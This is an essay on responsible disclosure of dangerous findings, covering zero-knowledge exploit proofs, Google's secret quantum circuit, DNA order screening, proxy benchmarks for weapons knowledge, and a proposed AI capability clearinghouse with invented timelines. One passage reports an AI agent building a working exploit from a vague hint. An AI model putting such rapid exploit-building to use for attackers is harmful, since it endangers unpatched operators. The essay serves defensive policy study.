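A zero-knowledge proof convinces people that a statement is true without showing them why. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives a simple example, in which a public program adds two secret numbers and gets 5. The proof shows that somebody ran the program on numbers they knew and got that answer, but not whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

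For an exploit, the secret is the input that breaks the program:

1. The finder names the program and states a test for success, such as reading memory that should be off limits.
2. The finder runs the program on the secret input inside a simulated computer that records every step.
3. Software turns the record into equations that hold only if each step followed correctly from the one before, and condenses them into a short proof.
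4. Anyone can check the proof against the public program and the stated test, without seeing the input.

Proving every step of a program's run takes far more computing than running it. *Cheesecloth*, a 2023 paper by Cuéllar and colleagues, proved knowledge of exploits for old versions of real software, including one for Heartbleed. To make the proofs practical, the tool revealed some information about which parts of the program ran. The experiment showed that the method could work, but the flaws were already public, so it didn't test whether the method could keep an undisclosed flaw secret.

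### Google's hidden quantum circuits

In March 2026, Google tried to prove a new finding without revealing it. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin, much web traffic and many other systems. A large enough quantum computer could break it, though nobody has built one. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the attack would need fewer than half a million physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. That is almost 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. Google published the estimate but kept the circuit, the detailed sequence of operations, secret.

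Google's team wanted owners of vulnerable systems to start replacing their cryptography, which takes years. But a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence, so an unsupported claim that someone could soon break its cryptography might do damage even if false. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, say that such a claim could itself be an attack.

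The proof covers adding two points on the curve, the part of the calculation that takes the most computation. It shows that Google has a circuit below a stated size that gave the right answer on 9,024 test inputs. The testing program derived those inputs from the circuit itself, so the team couldn't simply choose easy ones. If the circuit failed on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing every test would be at most 0.99 to the power 9,024, or about 1 in 2 to the power 130.

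The full attack repeats this addition 28 times. In the version that uses the least memory, each addition takes at most 2.7 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time, plus about 0.2 million to look up values. The total is about 81 million gates, within the published limit of 90 million. The proof doesn't cover hardware. The estimates that an attack would need half a million qubits and could take nine minutes depend on assumptions about machines that don't exist yet.

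Not everyone relied on the proof. In *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026), a cryptography mailing list discussion, one member asked whether anyone had independently reviewed the attack. The member usually doubted claims with withheld details, but gave this one more credit because of the authors' reputations and because Google had sped up its timetable for replacing its own cryptography.

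That caution was sensible. Two weeks later, Trail of Bits produced a proof of an apparently better circuit, and Google's software accepted it. Bugs in the checking program had let the circuit break the rules of quantum computing and pass as using no Toffoli gates, when it used nearly 6 million. Google fixed the bugs, which didn't affect its scientific claims. The programmers had apparently left out some safety checks because each one adds to the computation a proof requires. Readers of such a proof have to trust the software instead of the scientist's word.

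The secret lasted two months, until Schrottenloher (2026) published a similar circuit, with full details and code, in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*.

| Circuit (version using the least memory) | Qubits for one addition | Toffoli gates for one addition | Is the design public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues | 1,175 | 2.7 million | No |
| Trail of Bits' forgery | 1,164 | 0 reported, about 6 million used | Yes |
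| Schrottenloher | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Yes |

Craig Gidney, who designed the improvement behind Google's circuits, had not expected the secret to last the year. *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) explains that the team had already published the key technique in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Gidney also thinks that proving a finding without revealing it draws attention to the problem, lets rivals know that a solution exists, and shows criminals whom to threaten for it. Gidney now favours publishing openly.

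This argument is strong for findings that take years to defend against, because a two-month delay barely helps. It is weaker for a software flaw that is already being patched. PHP's maintainers needed 71 days, so two months of secrecy would have covered most of their work. The proof also achieved Google's main aim of giving defenders a credible estimate. Defenders could start replacing their cryptography without the circuit.

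### Screening DNA orders in secret

DNA synthesis companies face a related problem when they screen orders for dangerous sequences. A customer's order may contain valuable unpublished research, and a complete list of dangerous sequences could guide an attacker. SecureDNA, a nonprofit screening service based in Switzerland, compares orders with the list without showing either side the other's data.

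The method relies on scrambling steps that can be undone in any order. Suppose a piece of the requested DNA is represented by the number 2. The DNA company cubes it and sends 8 to the screening service, which raises 8 to the power of its secret key, 5, and returns 32,768. The company takes the cube root and gets 32, which is 2 to the fifth power, although the service never received the 2. The service has also raised each number on its hazard list to the fifth power, so if 2 is on the list, the company's 32 will match an entry. Real systems use a kind of arithmetic in which nobody can work out the key from the answers. SecureDNA also divides the key among several servers, so no single operator holds all of it.

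After scrambling, two sequences that differ by one letter look unrelated, so the system finds only exact matches. SecureDNA therefore cuts orders into short pieces and adds predicted variants of the hazards to its list. AI-designed proteins are difficult for this approach because they can differ from the natural version in many places at once.

A hidden list is also harder for outsiders to check for omissions. Refusals still reveal information about the list, and a customer who could submit unlimited orders might work out its contents from the answers. The service has to know who its users are and limit how many orders they can submit, however good its cryptography is.

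### Testing with safer questions

Evaluators of AI models face a simpler version of the problem. A test of whether a model knows how to make a weapon would need dangerous questions and an answer key, and publishing them would spread the knowledge. Many tests therefore substitute questions about related but less dangerous knowledge. The best-known set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark of 2024, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It leaves out questions that its creators considered too sensitive to release.

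A stand-in test is accurate only if models that do well on the safer material also tend to do well on the dangerous material. If 20 of 100 models had a dangerous ability, and the test flagged 90% of those and 20% of the others, it would catch 18 dangerous models and miss two. It would also flag 16 harmless models, so nearly half of its alarms would be false.

Nobody can learn these error rates from the stand-in alone, so a small group has to give some models the real questions in private and compare the scores. Others then have some idea of how far to trust the public test, until models change enough that someone has to repeat the comparison. Laboratory stand-ins, such as the harmless proteins that Wittmann's team altered, have the same weakness.

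### When a rumour is enough

All these methods assume that hiding the details keeps the finding from attackers. In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, the OCaml maintainer mentioned earlier, reported evidence that it may not.

The case involved a single flaw in cohttp, a library that OCaml programs use to communicate over the web. After receiving a private report of the flaw, but before studying the proposed patch in detail, Madhavapeddy pointed an AI agent at the affected code and told it what general kind of mistake to look for. Claude Fable refused, but DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related problems, and the agent built an exploit that worked on a local server in under a minute.

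The probes that reached Madhavapeddy's website about ten minutes after the fix became public don't show that a rumour alone is enough to help attackers. Whoever sent them could have read the fix, which contains much more information than a rumour. The probes may also have come from automated scanners, which constantly try common attacks of this type on websites.

The agent's search is better evidence about rumours, but it was a single trial on a small amount of code, chosen by someone who already knew a flaw was there. It also doesn't show how often the same agent would have succeeded without the hint. A 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues, which Madhavapeddy cites, did make that comparison. An agent using GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 known flaws (87%) when it had their public descriptions, and one (7%) when it didn't. But a public description usually contains much more information than a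 rumour, and today's models need less help.

Other cases suggest the same. Chainguard found the PHP flaw in one night after a hint, and Schrottenloher matched Google's circuit after learning that it existed. Daniel Stenberg writes that as soon as curl announces flaws and fixes, many researchers use AI models to look for similar mistakes. Far more people are also searching than before. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone, said in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that the project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. About three quarters of them contained something that needed attention.

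The danger of announcing a finding therefore depends on how much the announcement narrows an attacker's search. Anthropic had reported flaws in 680 projects by November. If an AI search of one project cost $100, searching all of them would cost $68,000, while an attacker who knew which project to search would spend only $100. A bare fingerprint doesn't narrow the search at all, and the severity ratings that Anthropic adds later barely narrow it. Project Zero's announcements narrow it a lot, because they name the product.

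A zero-knowledge proof of an exploit has the same drawback. People can't check it without knowing which program it concerns, so publishing it also shows attackers where to look. It would be safer to give such a proof privately to a vendor that doubts a stranger's report, or to publish it once the flaw's existence is widely known and operators need a reason to act before the patch arrives.

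## Who needs which information, and when?

A hint can help an attacker, so only people who can do something useful with a finding should hear of it early. Each of them needs enough detail to do that work and enough notice to finish it in time. Most of the times in this table are rough estimates, but those for PHP, screening software and outside evaluators come from real cases.

| Audience | Least detail that lets them act | Time they need | Risk of telling them |
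|---|---|---|---|
| People who write the fix | How the attack works, usually with a demonstration | Weeks; 71 days for PHP | They may stall, or leak a working attack |
| Distributors | The patch and the affected versions | Days to prepare packages, often months for phones | One may release early, as Chainguard did |
| Operators | Product, severity and what to do | Hours to disconnect a system, weeks to patch, years for some machinery | There are too many of them to keep a secret |
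| Security firms | What an attack looks like on a network | Days to write blocking rules | Their rules can give the method away |
| DNA synthesis companies | Updated screening software, without the sequences | One or two weeks for a narrow fix, months for a broad one | A record of what gets past screening would guide an attacker |
| Public health bodies | The kind of outbreak to expect and the traits to watch for | Days to alert laboratories, many months for a vaccine | The traits show an attacker what to aim for |
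| Governments | Severity, evidence and who is exposed | Hours to pass on a warning, months to fund a defence | An agency may use the finding for its own attacks |
| Outside evaluators | Access to the model and the lab's results | Two to three weeks for a focused test | Someone may steal their access |
| Rival AI labs | Which ability appeared and how to test for it | Days to test, weeks to add safeguards | They learn that the ability is within reach |
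| The public | Whether they are affected and what to do | Minutes to update a phone | Attackers read the same notice |

The people who need the most detail often finish their work first. A maintainer has to understand how the attack works, but may repair the code within weeks. Operators can act on just a product name and an instruction, but they may take longer because they can have thousands of machines to update.

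### How long defenders take

Verizon's 2026 annual data breach report found that organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch a vulnerability, up from 32 a year earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. The 13,000 organisations in the study had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as exploited by attackers, down from 38%. The typical organisation had 16 listed flaws to fix, up from 11. AI probably didn't cause the slowdown, because the data predates the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes.

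*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) adds figures from Qualys, a security company that supplied data for the study. Four weeks after a flaw joined the government's list, 35% of its instances were still open, and 9% looked likely to stay open. Yet the median instance took only nine days to close. An instance seems to mean one flaw on one machine, whereas an organisation hasn't fully patched a flaw until it has patched every affected machine, and an attacker may need only one that is still open. Organisations closed 12% of instances before the flaw was listed, using the same public advisories as everyone else, so operators can act quickly without secret details.

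Phone users often have to wait for distributors to pass on security fixes. *Aftershock* (2026) tracked how fixes for the core of Linux reached the versions that Android devices use. Across 397 combinations of a flaw and a version, the median delay was at least 71 days, and at least 44% still had no fix after 90 days.

Factories and water plants can rarely stop their equipment. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (2025) attributes their slow patching to maintenance schedules, the need for the manufacturer's approval and the variety of equipment. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) found about 1,200 industrial controllers on the internet with a severe flaw that had been public since January 2018, though some may have been decoys. The manufacturer was also still offering, apparently without a warning, a version with a flaw it had patched in 2021. Sometimes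 there is no fix to install. According to the industrial security company Dragos, 26% of advisories in 2025 contained no patch or mitigation.

Hospitals have similar trouble. For *Patching Up* (2025), Kustosch, Gañán and colleagues interviewed 23 people at nine healthcare organisations and three manufacturers. Some devices got updates every quarter and others every few years. Technicians usually had to visit each device, sometimes between patients, and one organisation took six months to update 200 heart-monitoring machines. Before a hospital can install a security update, the manufacturer has to confirm that it is safe, which can take three months or longer, according to NHS Digital's *Guidance on protecting connected medical devices*. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of Healthcare Organizations Report Medical Device Cyber-Attacks* reports a survey by the security company RunSafe in which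 44% of healthcare organisations said they used devices with known, unpatched flaws.

In biology, the makers of screening software fixed the ricin gap within a week or two, but extending the fix to other proteins took months. There seems to be no public record of how quickly DNA companies install such updates.

Vaccines take much longer. CEPI, an international body that funds vaccine development, wants a vaccine to be ready within 100 days of a pandemic threat being recognised. For COVID-19, 326 days passed between the publication of the virus's genome on 11 January 2020 and Britain's authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. That was very fast by earlier standards, but most people still waited months for a dose.

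### How long should early notice last?

The early notice period has to be longer than the defender's response time and end before attackers have the finding. If a defender needs 30 days to respond and attackers will have the finding after 60, any period between the two works. A period closer to 30 days is safer, because nobody knows exactly when attackers will have the finding, and waiting longer gains little once the defence is ready. If the defender needs 60 days and attackers will have the finding after 30, no period meets both conditions.

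| Defender's task | Time defenders need | Time until attackers catch up | Useful period of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a patch in private | 30 days (assumed) | 60 days (assumed) | 30 to 60 days |
| Install a published patch on every machine | 43 days | 1 day, as after the PaperCut disclosure | None |
| Repair one gap in screening software | 14 days | 90 days (assumed) | 14 to 90 days |
| Develop a vaccine against a threat that a new AI model makes possible | 326 days | 120 to 210 days, the estimated lead over open-weight models | None |

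A single software flaw can therefore leave the maintainer enough time and the operator none. Longer private notice won't help the operator, but defences that are quicker to put in place can. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* lists several that industrial plants use, including putting vulnerable machines on a separate network and blocking malicious traffic before it reaches them. Some hospitals already isolate medical devices this way.

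Disconnecting a machine may take an hour even if patching it takes a year. But disconnecting it can interrupt a patient's treatment or a town's water supply, so operators need an honest account of how severe the flaw is to decide whether the interruption is worthwhile.

When the full defence will take years, it makes more sense to slow attackers down. A lab can restrict its model, and a biologist can leave the method out of a paper. Meanwhile, governments can prepare without revealing anything about the finding, for example by stocking protective masks or funding vaccines against whole families of viruses. If some attackers already have the finding and no defence exists, publishing the method would only add attackers, but people at risk should still hear how to limit the damage.

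### A clearinghouse for AI findings

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al.) proposes a US clearinghouse that would do for dangerous AI abilities what CERT/CC does for software flaws. Developers of the most advanced models would have to report to it. Contracted evaluators, independent researchers and whistleblowers could also report.

The clearinghouse would identify the type of danger in each report and send the report to a working group of agencies, companies and outside experts. The proposal tentatively names an agency to lead each group.

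| Danger | Proposed lead |
|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Department of Health and Human Services |
| Chemical weapons | Department of Homeland Security |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | National Nuclear Security Administration |
| Hacking, and deception or manipulation | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency |
| Models that act on their own | The clearinghouse itself |

The proposal would sort reports by the response they require, as CISA does with software flaws. CISA's categories run from "Track", for a flaw that needs watching, to "Act", for one that needs an urgent response. The President and the National Security Council would hear about any danger that could kill hundreds of people.

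In one of the proposal's hypothetical cases, academic researchers discover before release that a biological design tool has become much better at designing viruses. Many more people could have a similar tool within 6 to 12 months. The clearinghouse alerts health and defence officials, who confirm the finding in a government laboratory. They then ask the developer to check its users, work with DNA companies on better screening, and explore whether the tool can help design vaccines.

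The proposal doesn't say how long these steps should take. It calls for a deadline for developers to report their findings and cites as precedents two US rules that give operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours, and federal agencies one hour, to report cyberattacks. It sets no limit on how long the clearinghouse may take to warn defenders, though such a limit matters just as much. If a report reached officials in three days but then waited three months in a queue, the delay could use up half the lead over open-weight models.

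Kraprayoon and colleagues estimate that 15 staff with $8 million a year could handle 100 to 1,000 reports, or about 7 to 67 per person. That estimate may now be too optimistic. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* attributes the closure of bug-reporting programmes at curl and HackerOne to a backlog of reports that people couldn't check fast enough. The clearinghouse could prioritise reports from known labs and evaluators, as the 2024 proposal suggests, but it would also have to sample reports from strangers, or it might miss an important one.

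Little of the plan exists as proposed. It built on a 2023 executive order that made companies report some test results to the Commerce Department, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Other arrangements now cover parts of what it proposed, including California's reporting rules, the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement and the voluntary federal framework of June 2026. As far as is publicly known, none makes one office responsible for sorting findings and warning hospitals, DNA companies and software maintainers, though officials may do some of this privately.

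### Objections to the clearinghouse

A collection of reports on dangerous models would attract spies. The proposal would limit what a thief could take by leaving training methods out of the reports and giving each working group only what it needs. It would also exempt trade secrets from freedom of information requests. A theft would still be harmful, because even a list of which models have which abilities would help a thief choose what to steal next.

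Companies may worry that regulators will use their reports against them, and researchers might break the law by running a test that shows a model can work out nuclear secrets. The proposal recommends legal protection modelled on a 2015 US law about sharing information on cyber threats. This protection should cover reporting and good-faith testing, but a company that reports a danger and then ignores it should still be liable for the harm.

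The proposal offers much less against the risk that the government will use a finding to attack others. It mentions agreements restricting how agencies use a report, and public signals that the US won't turn a capability into a weapon. Outsiders couldn't easily check either. The US process for deciding whether to reveal software flaws has the same conflict of interest. A stricter rule could keep working details from intelligence agencies until defenders have a fix, unless they are needed to help build it.

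Kraprayoon and colleagues argue that the government should have the central role because it is responsible for national security and has expertise on weapons that is hard to find elsewhere. If a government office isn't possible, they would accept an independent coordinator, perhaps at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC. Foreign companies might trust an independent coordinator more, but it would have less access to classified information.

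An American office would also tend to warn Americans first. The proposal focuses on the US because most leading developers are there, and leaves other countries' reporting systems to later research. It would allow warnings to allies, but a hospital in a non-allied country might be warned last. The clearinghouse could reduce this bias by sending protective advice to foreign and domestic defenders at the same time, while restricting the method to those who need it.

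### The Traffic Light Protocol

People who pass on a finding can label it to show how widely recipients may share it. A British government security centre created the Traffic Light Protocol for this purpose in the early 2000s. FIRST, an international association of security incident response teams, now maintains the protocol and sets out the current version in *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* (2022).

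| Label | Who may see the message |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individual recipients |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need to know |
| GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not through public channels |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

Under FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a security firm with 5,000 clients could pass an AMBER warning to every client that needs it, but would have to keep an AMBER+STRICT warning within the firm. A recipient who wants to share more widely must get the source's explicit permission, as the protocol's first version also required.

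The labels depend on trust and have no legal force of their own. They also don't show when a restriction ends. The sender of an embargoed finding should therefore add a release date, an emergency contact and any limits on how recipients may use the information.

### Invented case: a critical software flaw

A researcher finds a flaw that lets attackers take over servers running a popular file-transfer program. The maintainers have paid staff, so the researcher sets a 30-day deadline.

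| Day | Who learns | What they learn | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The maintainers | The full report, a demonstration and the deadline | RED |
| 20 | Distributors and a few security firms | Distributors get the patch, and security firms get the signs of an attack | AMBER+STRICT |
| 27 | National cybersecurity agencies and operators of essential services | An urgent update is coming on day 30, but not for which product | AMBER+STRICT |
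| 30 | Everyone | The patch, the affected versions and what to do if they can't install it | CLEAR |
| 45 | Operators whose servers are still exposed | A direct warning from their national agency | CLEAR |
| 180 | Owners of equipment that still has no patch | A reminder to keep it isolated or replace it | CLEAR |

The notice on day 27 lets operators arrange for staff to be available without showing attackers where to look. At the median speed in Verizon's study, an organisation that starts patching on day 30 won't finish until day 73, so the temporary measures have to be released with the patch.

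Makers of medical devices that contain the program might get the patch on day 20 and need until day 110 to check it. Making everyone else wait until then would expose far more people, so hospitals should isolate those devices in the meantime.

If attackers break into a server on day 10, operators should hear that day which feature to turn off, even though the patch isn't ready. If a second researcher reports the flaw on day 12, the maintainers should release the patch as soon as it works. If the patch is still unfinished on day 30, the researcher should publish the protective advice but keep the demonstration private.

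### Invented case: a gap in sequence screening

A university team discovers that two widely used screening tools miss altered versions of a known toxin. The team has not made any of these versions in the laboratory.

| Day | Who learns | What they learn | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The makers of the two tools | The altered sequences that got through | RED |
| 2 | The clearinghouse and government biosecurity officials | A gap exists, and roughly how many suppliers it affects | AMBER+STRICT |
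| 14 | DNA companies in the industry consortium | They should install an update and screen recent orders again | AMBER+STRICT |
| 30 | Other suppliers, through their governments | The same instructions | AMBER+STRICT |
| 90 | All these suppliers | A broader update covers related proteins | AMBER+STRICT |
| 120 | The clearinghouse | Which suppliers have installed both updates | AMBER+STRICT |
| 180 | Everyone | The gap existed and how the tools changed | CLEAR |

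The suppliers never need the altered sequences, because the updated software checks the orders. On day 180, the team publishes its paper and gives the sequences to a body that vets researchers, as Microsoft did with IBBIS. Public health bodies need to act only if a dangerous order has already gone out.

If the second screening turns up a suspicious order on day 16, the company should contact the police and health officials that day. If many suppliers still lack the update on day 120, the team can delay its paper, but only if those suppliers are likely to install it. Regulators and customers can put more pressure on a supplier that refuses to install it. If other researchers publish the same discovery on day 50, the team should confirm that an update exists and continue to withhold the sequences.

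### Invented case: a model passes a biological danger threshold

A lab tests an unreleased model and can't rule out that it would significantly help a novice make a known biological weapon. The lab stops the release and restricts who can use the model internally.

| Day | Who learns | What they learn | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The clearinghouse | Which threshold the model may have passed, the evidence and the planned safeguards | AMBER+STRICT |
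| 3 | The health department's working group and an outside evaluator | The group gets the results, and the evaluator gets access to the model | AMBER+STRICT |
| 14 | Rival labs | The general kind of ability and how to test for it safely | AMBER+STRICT |
| 21 | The lab and the working group | The evaluator's findings | RED |
| 30 | DNA companies and public health bodies | Which customers or orders need closer checks, and what kind of outbreak to prepare for | AMBER+STRICT |
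| 60 | Everyone | The lab releases the model with safeguards, its danger rating and advice for defenders | CLEAR |
| 180 | The clearinghouse and the defenders it warned | Whether open-weight models have caught up and which defences are ready | AMBER+STRICT |

The evaluator's 18 days match the time SecureBio took to test GPT-6.2 Astra. If open-weight developers catch up four to seven months after the release on day 60, they will do so between day 180 and day 270. That gives DNA companies at least 150 days from their warning, which is enough time to update their software and check customers more carefully.

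A vaccine is much less certain. Work that began on day 30 would finish on day 130 under the 100-day goal, but on day 356 at the speed of the first COVID-19 vaccine. Developers also might not know which vaccine to make, because a test score doesn't show which pathogen an attacker would choose. Health agencies would do better to spend the time on protective equipment, existing drugs, and laboratories that can detect many diseases.

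If the evaluator shows on day 21 that the lab misread its tests, the lab can release the model sooner and tell everyone who received its warning. If someone steals the model on day 25, DNA companies and health bodies should hear immediately instead of on day 30. The same applies if a rival lab's test on day 16 shows that an open-weight model already has the ability. In that case, keeping the first lab's model off the market would do little to protect people, and the public advice planned for day 60 should come out as soon as it is ready.
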